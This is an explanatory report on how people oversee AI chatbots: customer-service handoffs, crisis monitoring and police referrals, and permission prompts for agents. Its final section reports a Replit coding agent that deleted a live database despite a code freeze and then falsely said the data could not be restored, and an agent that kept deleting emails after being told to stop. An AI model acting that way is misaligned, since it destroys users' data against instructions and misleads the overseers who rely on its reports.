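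Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models released in 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. On average the models were 88% confident and 79% correct. Overconfidence of that size can reverse the decision to hand off a conversation. A chatbot that reports 92% confidence appears to have an 8% chance of error, so the company leaves it to handle the 120-dollar case. If it is overconfident by nine percentage points, its real chance of error is 17%. A handoff would then save 14% of 120 dollars, or 16.80 dollars, which is more than twice the cost of the agent.

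The models were most overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. When predicting a person's age at death to within a year, their average confidence was 34%, but their chance of being right was under 10%. A company that hands a conversation to a person whenever the chatbot's confidence falls below a fixed level will therefore tend to leave hard questions with the chatbot and send some easy ones to a person. Models that reason through a problem before answering were much better calibrated on this task, so newer chatbots may do better.

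Models also seem to favour their own answers. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) tested whether a model's confidence in an answer depended on whether the model or the user had given it. For one group of wrong answers, confidence was close to zero when the user had given them, but as high as 60% when the model had. The study also found that confidence was largely independent of whether the answer was right, whereas Michael and colleagues found a strong relationship between the two. A retailer therefore cannot assume that either result holds for its own chatbot, but it can check by having staff mark a sample of answers and comparing the results with the confidence the chatbot reported.

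Another method is to generate several answers to the same question and check how much they agree. Disagreement is a useful warning that an answer may be wrong. But a chatbot can also give the same wrong answer every time, for example if it relies on an out-of-date returns policy, so agreement is only weak evidence that the answer is right.

### Learning when to hand over

Researchers in a field called learning to defer train a system to decide when to answer and when to pass a case to an expert. They want the system to hand over the cases a person would handle better, which are not always the ones it is unsure about. If nobody knows where a lost parcel is, the chatbot may be very uncertain, but a human agent may have no better answer.

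To train such a system, a company needs to know how often its experts are right and what they cost. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) points out that earlier methods generally assumed this information was already available, although collecting it also costs money.

A live chatbot has a further problem, because staff check its answers only when it hands the question over. If its first few answers about warranties happen to be right, the system may rate the chatbot as reliable on warranties and stop sending those questions to staff. Any later mistakes would then go unnoticed.

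Saketos and colleagues deal with this by deliberately using, for each level of confidence, the lowest accuracy reasonably compatible with the answers staff have checked so far. Over a planned run of 10,000 queries, nine correct answers out of ten would count as an accuracy of only about 20%, while 900 out of 1,000 would count as about 85%. The system therefore hands over many questions at first and fewer as evidence accumulates. It also takes the length of the queue into account.

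The method was tested on mathematical and medical questions rather than customers' questions, and it relies on the chatbot's accuracy staying constant. A new returns policy, for example, could make previously correct answers wrong. Continuing to send staff a small random sample of the chatbot's answers would help catch such changes.

### The Taobao experiment

The strongest field evidence comes from Taobao's test, which lasted 17 days and covered 647 workers and 680,676 chats. Alibaba randomly assigned 302 workers to supervise the chatbot in standardised chats while handling their other chats themselves. The other 345 handled every chat without the chatbot.

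In the standardised chats, average duration fell by about 15%, but customer ratings also fell, by 0.41 points on a five-point scale. The main analysis found no clear change in the share of customers who came back with the same problem within seven days, though a second analysis, by the hour, found a rise of 2.5 percentage points.

Wang and colleagues then compared the chatbot's chats with similar ones that a person handled throughout. They report changes in the logarithm of duration as if they were percentage changes, which exaggerates large falls and understates rises. The table gives ordinary percentages, so their 64.6% fall in duration becomes 48%.

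| What happened | Share of the chatbot's chats | Duration | Repeat contacts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot finished alone | 35% | −48% | No clear change | −0.86 |
| Software detected a request beyond the chatbot's abilities | 44% | +21% | No clear change | No clear change |
| The worker chose to take over | 12% | +10% | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |
| Software detected frustration | 9% | +50% | +6 points | −0.93 |

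Handoffs for technical reasons worked well. They took longer, but customers were about as satisfied as if they had dealt with a person from the start. Handoffs prompted by customer frustration usually came late in the chat and went badly. Workers sent fewer messages after taking over (8.9 on average, compared with 10 in technical cases) and did less to find a solution. Wang and colleagues suggest that workers put in less effort when a chat already seems bound to fail.

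The comparison probably overstates how much damage the late handoff did. The researchers matched chats by the problem, the customer's first message and the worker's record, among other things. But a chat enters the late-handoff group only if the customer becomes frustrated, and some of those customers would have become frustrated with a person too. Alibaba could test this by making the software more sensitive for a random half of customers.

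Customers also gave low ratings when the chatbot finished alone, although they were no more likely to come back. Wang and colleagues attribute the low ratings to the chatbot's manner rather than to a failure to solve the problem. Only 17% of all chats received a rating, and customers who didn't leave one may have felt differently. The chatbot dates from 2024, and a current one could probably finish more chats alone.

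Smaller tests show how easily a company can misjudge handoffs by measuring the wrong thing. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) describes a company's randomised test of a new version of its support assistant, run in March 2026 with 2,674 users. The share of replies that offered a person fell from 9.6% to 2.5%, but the rate of actual handoffs hardly changed, at 8.6% and 8.2%. Counting offers would have wrongly suggested that far fewer customers were reaching staff. The handoff rate also doesn't show whether the right customers got through.

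*Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) discusses when a chatbot that sorts urgent cases should hand a conversation to a person. In the developers' own tests, more than 90% of the chatbot's handoffs were appropriate, and it handed over more than 90% of the cases that needed a person. If it handed over exactly 90% of those cases, 100 of every 1,000 customers who needed a person would be left with the chatbot.

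### Approving drafts instead

A company can also have a human agent review every reply. The software drafts it, and the agent sends it, edits it or ignores it. This avoids an awkward transfer halfway through the conversation and gives the agent a chance to notice the sparks before the customer receives an answer.

Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, tested this arrangement in a randomised trial with 5,940 fairly new Taobao agents in early 2024. The software drafted a diagnosis and a solution at the start of each chat. Access to these drafts cut the time to identify the problem by 8% and total chat time by 1%, and raised ratings by 0.04 points. Repeat contacts within three days did not change. Agents used the drafts in about a fifth of chats and sent them unedited about three times as often as they edited them.

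The best agents did worse with the drafts. Their ratings fell and more of their customers came back, apparently because the agents spent longer in other chats and replied more slowly. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 agents at firms supporting business software and found a similar but smaller decline in quality among the most skilled. Across all the agents, though, issues resolved per hour rose 15% on average, and customers asked for a manager less often.

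Having a chatbot draft replies for an agent still requires a person in every conversation, so it saves much less than a chatbot that works alone. If drafts help agents resolve 15% more issues per hour, the 7-dollar conversation costs about 6.10 dollars. At the same error rates as before, using a person is then worthwhile if an error costs at least 122 dollars, rather than 140. This approach therefore suits conversations that a company wants a person to handle anyway, provided the agent reads the drafts.

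### Speed, access and the incentive to block it

The case for automating routine questions is strong. A customer who wants to know at 3 a.m. whether a payment went through gains little from waiting for a person. Taobao receives up to a million chats a day during big promotions, and chats that its chatbot finished alone took about half as long. Automation also helped customers the chatbot never served. Workers who supervised it gave their other chats more uninterrupted attention, and ratings for those chats rose by 0.09 points.

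Customers nevertheless use chatbots less than they would if they cared only about saving time. In online experiments reported in *Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service* (Kagan, Hathaway and Dada, 2025), people were reluctant to start with a service that might only transfer them to someone else. They also used the chatbot less when more was at stake. Telling them how long they would wait and what the chatbot could do made them more willing to try it.

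Some of this reluctance is reasonable, because a company and its customers do not bear the same costs. Suppose an error costs the company 100 dollars and the customer 400. A handoff would save 25 dollars on average, but the company would save only 5 of that and pay 7 for the agent. If it considers only its own costs, it will keep the customer with the chatbot. It may even profit from a mistake, because when a customer gives up on a valid refund, the company saves both the refund and the agent's time.

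This gives companies a motive to hide the option to reach a person, or to make customers rephrase a question several times before offering it. Managers who judge a chatbot by the share of conversations it finishes without staff will count a customer who gave up as a success. Counting repeat contacts also misses these customers. The Taobao experiment cannot show how many people fail to reach a person, because every chat had a worker assigned. A company could measure this by counting customers who asked for a person and left before reaching one.

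The risk of losing customers is one restraint on companies. Gartner (2026), a research and consulting firm, surveyed 3,566 customers and found that only 27% would try a chatbot again after a bad experience, while 87% considered access to a person essential. People do not always act as they say they will. In the same survey, 49% said they would have been willing to use a chatbot, but only 7% had used one in their most recent contact with a company. The law can also restrain companies by making them pay for their chatbots' mistakes, as a tribunal did with Air Canada, or by giving customers a right to reach a person.

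### Klarna's partial return to people

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, became the best-known example of replacing support staff with AI. It stopped hiring anyone but engineers in December 2023 and launched a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology early in 2024. According to Gizmodo, Klarna claimed that the chatbot handled two-thirds of customer-service conversations within its first month. EMARKETER's *Klarna backtracks AI customer service plans* reports that the company also said the chatbot did the work of 700 full-time agents and estimated that it would improve profits by $40 million. These are Klarna's own figures, and they measure volume and profit rather than how many customers got a correct answer.

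In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost and that the result was "lower quality", according to Fortune (2025). Klarna began testing a group of remote agents who could log in when they wanted to work. Siemiatkowski promised customers that "there will be always a human if you want" (PYMNTS, *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*). If Klarna keeps that promise, a customer's request is enough for a handoff, even when the cost rule favours the chatbot.

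This change, which news reports often described as a reversal, was small. The test had only two agents at the time, according to Mezha's *Шведська фінтех-компанія Klarna заявляла, що ШІ замінить службу підтримки*, a Ukrainian report based on Bloomberg's. Siemiatkowski hoped the new agents would eventually replace the few thousand Klarna already used through outside firms, so the plan did not necessarily mean more people in customer service. Klarna still did not replace most employees who left.

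By early 2026 Klarna's workforce had fallen from about 7,000 in 2022 to about 3,000, and its chief executive, Siemiatkowski, expected fewer than 2,000 by 2030, according to Entrepreneur's *This Fintech Giant Plans to Cut One-Third of Roles By 2030*. The jobs he expected to last involved relationships with retailers and other business partners. In November 2026 Klarna announced another assistant in *From returns to restaurant bookings*, which handles returns and drafts emails for the user to approve. Klarna is weak evidence that chatbots cannot do customer service, because although Siemiatkowski concluded that the company had cut the human part of that service too far, it kept the chatbot and went on automating.

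## Who should decide what happens when a chatbot user may be in danger?

Software can decide to show a distressed user a helpline number, because a mistake does little harm. A trained person should decide whether to tell a parent, a friend or the police, because that reveals something private and is hard to undo. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, broadly follows this division. But people can review only a small share of what users write, and their review doesn't always prevent harm. In one Canadian case, staff reviewed and banned an account without telling the police, eight months before its owner killed eight people.

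### From a careful reply to a police report

The mildest response is to continue the conversation with more care. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to refuse to give instructions for self-harm or violence, acknowledge what the user is feeling and encourage them to contact someone they trust. ChatGPT can also show a local helpline. Staff and outside clinicians made the human decisions behind these replies when they shaped the rules and the training. In December 2025, Anthropic described a similar first step for its chatbot Claude, in which a banner shows the user where to find help when software detects a possible crisis.

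Stronger responses involve other people and depend on whether the user or someone else is in danger. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse* reports that in 2025 OpenAI steered users who wrote about hurting themselves towards help, but sent threats against others to a human reviewer, who could tell the police. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) keeps this distinction and adds detail on who reviews what. The table shows the arrangements in late 2026.

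| Response | Who decides at OpenAI | Who else finds out |
|---|---|---|
| Continue with care, or show a helpline | ChatGPT, following rules that staff wrote | Nobody |
| End a chat that fixates on violence | Software, under a plan OpenAI announced in October 2026 | Nobody |
| Ban an account | Trained staff, after software flags it | Nobody, in most cases |
| Alert a parent about acute distress | Trained reviewers, if parent and teenager have linked their accounts | The parent, without access to the conversation |
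| Alert an adult user's chosen contact | Trained reviewers, if the user has named someone who accepted | The contact, without a transcript |
| Inform the police | Staff, after a deeper investigation, with mental-health experts in difficult cases | The police |

In May 2026, OpenAI introduced contact alerts, described in its *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026). An adult user names one other adult, who has a week to accept. If software later detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT warns the user that OpenAI may notify this contact and suggests how to start a conversation with them. A small team then reviews the case. If the reviewers agree that the risk is serious, OpenAI sends the contact a short message saying that self-harm came up and asking them to check in with the user.

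OpenAI aims to finish these reviews in under an hour. That is fast for a review team but slow for someone in immediate danger, so the helpline has to come first. OpenAI's published rule on informing the police covers only danger to others. If an adult has not named a contact, ChatGPT can urge them to call the emergency services, but the user decides whether to call.

### More conversations than people can read

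OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so this was about 1.2 million people a week. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* gives the same figure.

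If a reviewer spent 15 minutes on each person, the work would take 300,000 hours a week, or 7,500 people working 40 hours each. That is more than twice Klarna's entire workforce. The estimate leaves out breaks, training and any time spent contacting someone. It also excludes cases involving violence and other emergencies, such as those of the 0.07% of weekly users who showed possible signs of psychosis or mania.

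OpenAI warns that these estimates are initial and may change materially. A sign in a conversation does not prove that someone intends to act. But even if the true number were a fifth as large, OpenAI would need 1,500 full-time reviewers for this task alone.

The calculation also assumes that software has picked out exactly the right 1.2 million people, which no detector can do. As an invented example, suppose a good detector catches 95% of real cases and wrongly flags 1% of other users.

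- Real cases flagged: 95% of 1.2 million, or 1.14 million
- Other users flagged: 1% of 798.8 million, or about 7.99 million
- Share of flags that are right: 1.14 ÷ (1.14 + 7.99), or about 12.5%

About one in eight of the 9.1 million users the detector flags is in danger, because users who are not in danger outnumber those who are by more than 600 to one. The detector also misses 60,000 people who are in danger. OpenAI compares its task to testing for a rare disease, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Reviewing every flagged user would take about 57,000 staff.

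A second, more careful program could check the flagged conversations before a person sees them. If it kept 90% of the real cases and 5% of the false alarms, reviewers would receive 1.4 million cases, 72% of them real. The work would still require about 8,900 reviewers, and the two programs together would miss 174,000 people in danger. Like the manager who set the €50 refund limit, whoever sets the sensitivity of these programs therefore decides more cases than any reviewer.

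### How sure is sure enough?

Being right one time in eight can be good enough for one response and far too low for another. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, *B* the good that a response does when the danger is real, and *H* the harm it does when it is not. The response is worthwhile when

*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *H*, or equivalently *p* > *H* ÷ (*B* + *H*).

Suppose that showing a helpline to someone who doesn't need it does one-twentieth as much harm as showing it to someone in danger does good. The chatbot should then show the helpline whenever the chance of danger is above about 5%, so the detector's 12.5% is enough. Suppose also that a mistaken police visit does half as much harm as a justified one does good. The police should then be sent only if the chance is above about 33%, so sending them after every flag would be a serious mistake.

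Nobody can measure these harms and benefits precisely, and a second helpline message does less good than the first. But the rule explains why a company can let software decide when to suggest a helpline, while it needs a person's judgment, or much better evidence, before it tells anyone else that a user may be in danger.

OpenAI's plan to end chats automatically is open to doubt. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation when a user fixates on violence or on seriously harming someone, and that OpenAI may pause the account after repeated cases. Ending a chat denies the user further help with a plan, but it also ends any chance of calming them down in that conversation, and a determined user can open another chatbot.

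### How well do chatbots respond alone?

People will never see most of these conversations, so much depends on the chatbot's own replies. OpenAI says clinicians who compared answers in difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm found 52% fewer undesirable answers from GPT-5 than from the older GPT-4o. In automated tests on more than 1,000 such conversations, the updated GPT-5 behaved as intended in 91%, up from 77% for the previous version.

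OpenAI chose hard conversations for its tests, so a 9% failure rate is not typical of everyday use. However, OpenAI also defined what counted as a good answer and ran the tests itself. The clinicians agreed only 71–77% of the time on whether a response was desirable, so giving every case to a clinician would not remove disagreement about what to say.

In an independent study, *Evaluation of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Expert Clinicians in Suicide Risk Assessment* (2025), Ryan McBain and colleagues asked 13 clinicians to rate the risk posed by 30 questions about suicide, then put each question to ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Gemini 100 times. ChatGPT and Claude always answered the questions with the lowest risk and never directly answered those with the highest, but the three chatbots did not reliably distinguish the levels in between. A human reviewer could help most with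 these intermediate cases, but they are also the hardest for software to select for review.

Tests that ask single questions cannot show what happens over weeks of conversation. In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT might correctly point a user to a helpline at first, but that its safety training could weaken as the conversation went on, according to News' *ChatGPT accused in the suicide of a young man* (2025). Two months later OpenAI reported over 95% reliability in a new set of difficult long conversations. Newer models have since replaced all the models in these tests.

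### The Raine lawsuit

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. He had begun using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and later told it about his suicidal thoughts. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in August 2025. They accuse the company of selling a defective product that gave their son dangerous instructions, and of failing to warn parents about known dangers, as Thubron reports in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*.

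According to the parents' complaint, OpenAI's software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm content. If so, the software detected the danger, but nobody had the job of acting on what it found. OpenAI had not yet introduced its parental alerts.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. In its reply to the court, it blamed his "misuse" of the product and pointed out that its terms forbid users to seek advice on self-harm. It also said he had told ChatGPT that he had had suicidal thoughts since the age of 11 and that people he trusted had ignored his cries for help. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, answered that Adam had used ChatGPT exactly the way OpenAI had programmed it to act.

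ChatGPT directed Adam to help more than 100 times over nine months, according to Ferra.ru's *OpenAI попыталась оправдаться за доведение подростка до суицида их ботом ChatGPT*, a Russian report on OpenAI's defence over the teenager's suicide. Repeated signs of danger are a good reason to involve a person, because a helpline message that a user has already seen dozens of times is unlikely to achieve much the next time. OpenAI can still cite the referrals as evidence that its safeguards worked.

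The court has sealed the chat logs, so outsiders cannot check either side's account of them. Ferra.ru reports that a jury will hear the case. In November 2026, Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* still listed the case among the lawsuits against OpenAI and gave the parents' allegations and the company's denial, but no verdict.

A newer lawsuit concerns a death that came after OpenAI introduced parental alerts. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports that his parents allege that, 23 days before he died, he asked ChatGPT about ending his life, and it alerted neither them nor the authorities. No court has tested that claim. The alerts can reach only parents who have linked their account to their child's, and the teenagers who most want to hide something have a reason not to link them.

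### Tumbler Ridge

In February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and a brother at home, then five pupils and an education assistant at the local secondary school. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account the previous June.

In a letter to the Canadian government, O’Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, wrote that an automated system had detected the account and sent it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether it broke the rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not refer it to the police because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning", which was its threshold for a referral. The user later had a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the police had named her.

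The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's internal safety team recommended telling the police and that company leaders vetoed this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026), a Bloomberg report. They also say the decision lay with Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original decision or that investigators report to him.

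If the plaintiffs are right, the reviewers understood the danger but lacked the authority to act on it, while the people with that authority gave other reasons more weight. If OpenAI is right, its staff applied a threshold that was too strict. Adding another reviewer would have solved neither problem. A company could reduce the first problem by letting trained reviewers contact the police themselves, or by requiring any executive who overrules them to record the reasons and answer for the decision.

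OpenAI has since changed the threshold. A user no longer has to mention a target, a means and a time before staff can judge the danger imminent and credible, and O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the same account today. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* reports that Altman apologised to the town for not alerting the police. He thereby admitted that the decision turned out badly, but his apology does not establish that OpenAI was legally at fault or that a referral would have prevented the shooting. To prevent it, the police would have had to find grounds to act and then keep her from getting weapons for eight months.

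Victims, families and survivors had filed 37 claims against OpenAI by September 2026, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. British Columbia's government then sued OpenAI in California, asserting that one phone call to the police could have prevented the shooting. Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge* reports that OpenAI has refused to show the province the conversations. OpenAI gave them to the police after the shooting, but the public cannot judge how clear the warning was.

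Field (2026) reports in *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits* that on 18 November 2026 OpenAI told the federal court in California that it should not have a psychotherapist's duty to warn the authorities of a patient's credible threats. The comparison is limited because a reviewer, unlike a therapist, reads a stranger's messages and cannot ask further questions. But the reviewers in this case had seen enough to ban the account. No court has yet ruled on whether OpenAI should have warned anyone.

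### What happens after a referral

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement on its own initiative between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026) notes in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company did not say how many led to arrests or charges, which countries they concerned, or how the total compared with earlier quarters. Governments also ask OpenAI for data, and its *Trust & transparency* page lists 28 emergency requests for the first half of the year.

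In Florida, a 25-year-old man told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, which passed two months of messages to the local sheriff's office. Officers then visited the woman, who had saved threatening messages he had sent her directly. He pleaded guilty to three charges in August 2026 and received eight years' probation, according to 凤凰网's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), which draws on a USA Today story.

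Police in Brazil arrested a 36-year-old farmer in June 2026 after OpenAI reported messages about killing his eight-year-old son and attacking others. They held him for 54 days, then released him with an electronic tag because the investigation had been slow. He denies that he meant to harm his son, and his lawyer says he was talking nonsense to a chatbot. MDZ's *Le dijo a ChatGPT que quería matar a su hijo*, a BBC report in Spanish, says prosecutors had not charged him and police were still waiting for forensic results.

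The Florida case is much stronger evidence for referrals, because the woman's own records confirmed the danger. The Brazilian referral may have saved a child's life, or it may have put an innocent man in custody for nearly two months. Either way, the Brazilian police could hardly have ignored a warning that the killing might be only days away.

In both cases investigators received the user's messages without ChatGPT's replies. This does little to protect anyone's privacy and leaves out important context, since a violent sentence means something different if the chatbot had just asked for the next scene of a story. LBCI's Arabic report *عرضتُ 50 ألفاً ليقتله... محادثة مع ChatGPT تكشف والد حاول قتل طفله* says that legal experts objected to the missing replies, while specialists in digital law called for clear rules that allow intervention only against direct and concrete threats.

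### Privacy, trust and missed chances

The case for chatbot companies telling others more often is that they may be the only ones who know about a danger. A user can hide a plan from family and doctors but describe it to a chatbot for weeks. In its complaint, British Columbia also disputes that privacy prevented OpenAI from making a report in the Tumbler Ridge case. According to Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, the province says OpenAI already had the user's name, email address and approximate location, and that its privacy policy allowed it to share personal data with authorities to protect the public. The policy did not require OpenAI to do so.

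Critics of wider reporting worry about the many users who were never dangerous. A police visit can frighten or humiliate someone who was writing fiction or venting anger, and it can end in injury when officers meet a person in a mental-health crisis. Fear of a visit may also lead some suicidal people to stop mentioning their suicidal thoughts, and nothing would then prompt ChatGPT to show them a helpline or suggest that they talk to a friend.

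Protecting children is the strongest argument for monitoring, but Tech Policy Press' *Teen Safety Is the Price of Admission for OpenAI and Its Peers* warns that this argument has been used before to weaken privacy protections. It also questions whether safety and privacy must always conflict. Contact alerts are a good example of a design that serves both. The user agrees in advance, chooses who will be alerted and can change their mind, and the alert leaves out the conversation. Arthur Evans, who heads the American Psychological Association, supports the feature, arguing that social connection protects people in distress and that naming someone beforehand preserves their choice. His association worked with OpenAI on the feature.

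Contact alerts help only people who plan ahead and have someone they trust. They are also unsuitable for threats against others, since a user planning an attack is unlikely to sign up to have it reported. In those cases reviewers must still choose between telling the police and telling nobody, so the quality of their judgement matters most. OpenAI has promised a safety report in early 2027. The report would be far more useful if it included how many referrals were mistaken, but the company has not committed to publishing that.

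### What companion chatbot laws require

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, applies to companion chatbots, which it defines as systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs. It excludes bots that a business uses only for customer service. An operator may let a companion chatbot talk to users only if the operator has a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, such as a helpline, and the operator must publish the protocol's details.

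If the operator knows that a user is a child, the chatbot also has to say that it is AI and remind the child at least every three hours to take a break. From July 2027, operators must tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many crisis referrals they issued. People injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, similarly requires a protocol for detecting signs of suicide or self-harm and referring the user to crisis services. Users of any age must receive regular reminders that they are not talking to a person.

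Neither law requires a human decision. An operator can comply by having software detect the danger and display a helpline, without employing anyone to review the conversation or alert a parent or the police. That is a sensible minimum for a small company, which might otherwise have untrained staff reading intimate conversations. California will collect the number of helpline messages shown, but that count can't show whether they reached the right people, or how often a user saw the same message repeatedly while nobody else knew about the danger.

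## When should a chatbot ask permission before it acts?

A chatbot should ask before it does something that is hard to undo, costs money, reveals private information or affects other people. It should ask about little else, because people who see many harmless requests tend to stop reading them. OpenAI and Anthropic both broadly follow this principle, but they differ on which actions need permission. Both now offer automatic checks in place of many of the requests.

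### Acting and answering

If a chatbot gives the wrong time for a train, the user can still check the timetable before paying, but if the chatbot buys the ticket itself, the user may not notice the mistake until after the purchase, when they see the receipt.

A chatbot that acts uses the user's accounts, so colleagues who receive an email it sent will reasonably assume that the user wrote it. One request can lead to dozens of steps, and a step that looks harmless alone may do harm after the earlier ones. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who wants an auditor to receive only summary totals. The chatbot later asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv, which by then contains the raw invoices. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so a permission prompt that shows only these gives the user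 no reason to refuse.

### Five ways to divide the decision

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to clear out an inbox of 5,000 emails. If she has to approve every action, she stays in the loop but may face thousands of prompts. Many people switch the prompts off to avoid this. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of damage to users' files by AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves). In 80 of these cases, the agent acted under automatic approval. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, for example because it showed a command without its effect on the files.

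She could instead approve a plan, such as deleting everything older than a year except messages from her bank. Reading it first, she might notice that it would delete her tax receipts. But a plan can't cover everything the chatbot will find, so it helps to check again partway through. In an experiment with 48 people, *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that confirming at intermediate points cut completion time by about 14%, and 81% of participants preferred it to confirming only at the end.

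In a third design, the chatbot asks permission only for listed kinds of action. For example, it could read and label emails freely but would need permission to delete any. How well this works depends on whether the list includes the right actions.

The user could also watch the chatbot and interrupt it. OpenAI's former *ChatGPT agent* had a "watch mode" that required the user to supervise it on certain websites. Users' attention is likely to fade, as drivers' does in a Level 2 car. A chatbot may also delete hundreds of emails before the user can interrupt.

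Finally, she could let the chatbot finish and then review the result herself, provided she can undo it. For example, the chatbot could move old emails to a folder for 30 days before deleting them. Programmers often work this way because they can inspect new code before adding it to a project. Devin, a coding agent, has the user approve a plan at the start and review the finished code, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). Reviewing afterward is less suitable for sending emails, because nobody can reliably take back one that has gone to the wrong person.

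### Sorting actions by risk

Reversibility matters a great deal because a later review can correct a mistake only if the action can be undone. The amount of money involved matters because it limits how bad a mistake can be, as with the retailer's €50 refund limit. Exposure of private data needs separate treatment because reading a medical record leaves it unchanged, but nobody can undo the disclosure. Effects on third parties also deserve extra weight, since a friend who receives a mistaken cancellation, for instance, never agreed to let a chatbot manage the invitation.

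OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* uses similar criteria. An action may need more review if it affects another service, exposes sensitive information or is difficult to undo. Mistral, a French AI company, advises users in *Safety and approvals* to pre-authorise read-only functions and to approve deletions and broad edits manually until they are confident.

Irreversible actions seem rare enough for a chatbot to ask permission before each one. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that 0.8% of nearly a million sampled actions were irreversible. However, Claude itself classified the actions, and almost half were in software engineering, where people can often restore an earlier version.

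Software can also sort an agent's tools into the wrong categories. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested software that sorts tools by what their names and descriptions suggest they do. If a user had banned a category such as deletion, the software would have failed to stop 14% of the tools in that category and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. A tool's description also leaves out the circumstances in which it is used. The same command may delete a duplicate photograph or the only copy.

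### What ChatGPT and Claude ask about

ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's product for longer tasks, and Anthropic's Claude in Chrome can both operate a web browser. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT asks the user to confirm actions that are hard to reverse or that create a financial or legal commitment. OpenAI's guidance on website tools lists more examples. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes three modes. In Manual mode, Claude asks before each action. In Auto mode, software reviews each action and blocks unsafe ones. In Skip mode, Claude acts without asking and without automatic review.

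| Action | ChatGPT | Claude in Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Open a new website | Asks by default; the user can choose an automatic check or allow every site | Depends on the mode and the site |
| Buy something | Asks | Prohibited in every mode |
| Permanently delete data | Asks | Prohibited in every mode |
| Enter or share sensitive information | Asks | Asks in every mode; card and identity data prohibited |
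| Change permissions | Asks | Asks in every mode |
| Send a message | Asks | Depends on the mode |

OpenAI lets the user decide whether the chatbot should make a purchase, while Anthropic doesn't allow the user to delegate purchases. Anthropic's ban protects people who would approve a purchase too quickly, but it also means they have to complete the purchase themselves. Anthropic is less strict than OpenAI about messages, since Claude in Auto mode may send one without asking the user first.

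Anthropic's rules also seem to conflict. The company describes Skip as a mode in which Claude never pauses to ask, but it also requires Claude to get explicit permission for some actions in every mode. A user who chooses Skip cannot tell which rule will apply.

### The Replit deletion

A stated rule protects the user only if something enforces it. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the business community SaaStr, was testing a coding agent from the software company Replit. He had told it not to change any code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). The project was also under a "code and action freeze", meant to stop all changes to the live system.

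The agent deleted the live database anyway. Fortune (2025) reports that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he recovered it himself. The Stack points out that Replit's own documentation described a way to return to an earlier checkpoint and undo changes to the database.

When Lemkin questioned the agent, it produced an apology that mentioned panic. A language model can generate such an explanation whatever the real cause, so the apology is little evidence of what happened. The agent was able to delete the data because Lemkin's instruction was only text for the model to follow and did not remove the agent's access. A read-only connection to the live database would have prevented the deletion, however the model interpreted his words.

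Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, called the deletion unacceptable. Replit began automatically separating development databases from live ones, improved its recovery tools and started work on a mode in which the agent can only plan. The database separation is an enforced limit, so it does not depend on Lemkin noticing a problem or the model following his instructions.

Yan describes a similar case in which a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox and carried on when she told it to stop. She seemed able to approve its actions and to interrupt them, but neither gave her control in practice.

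### How supervision changes with experience

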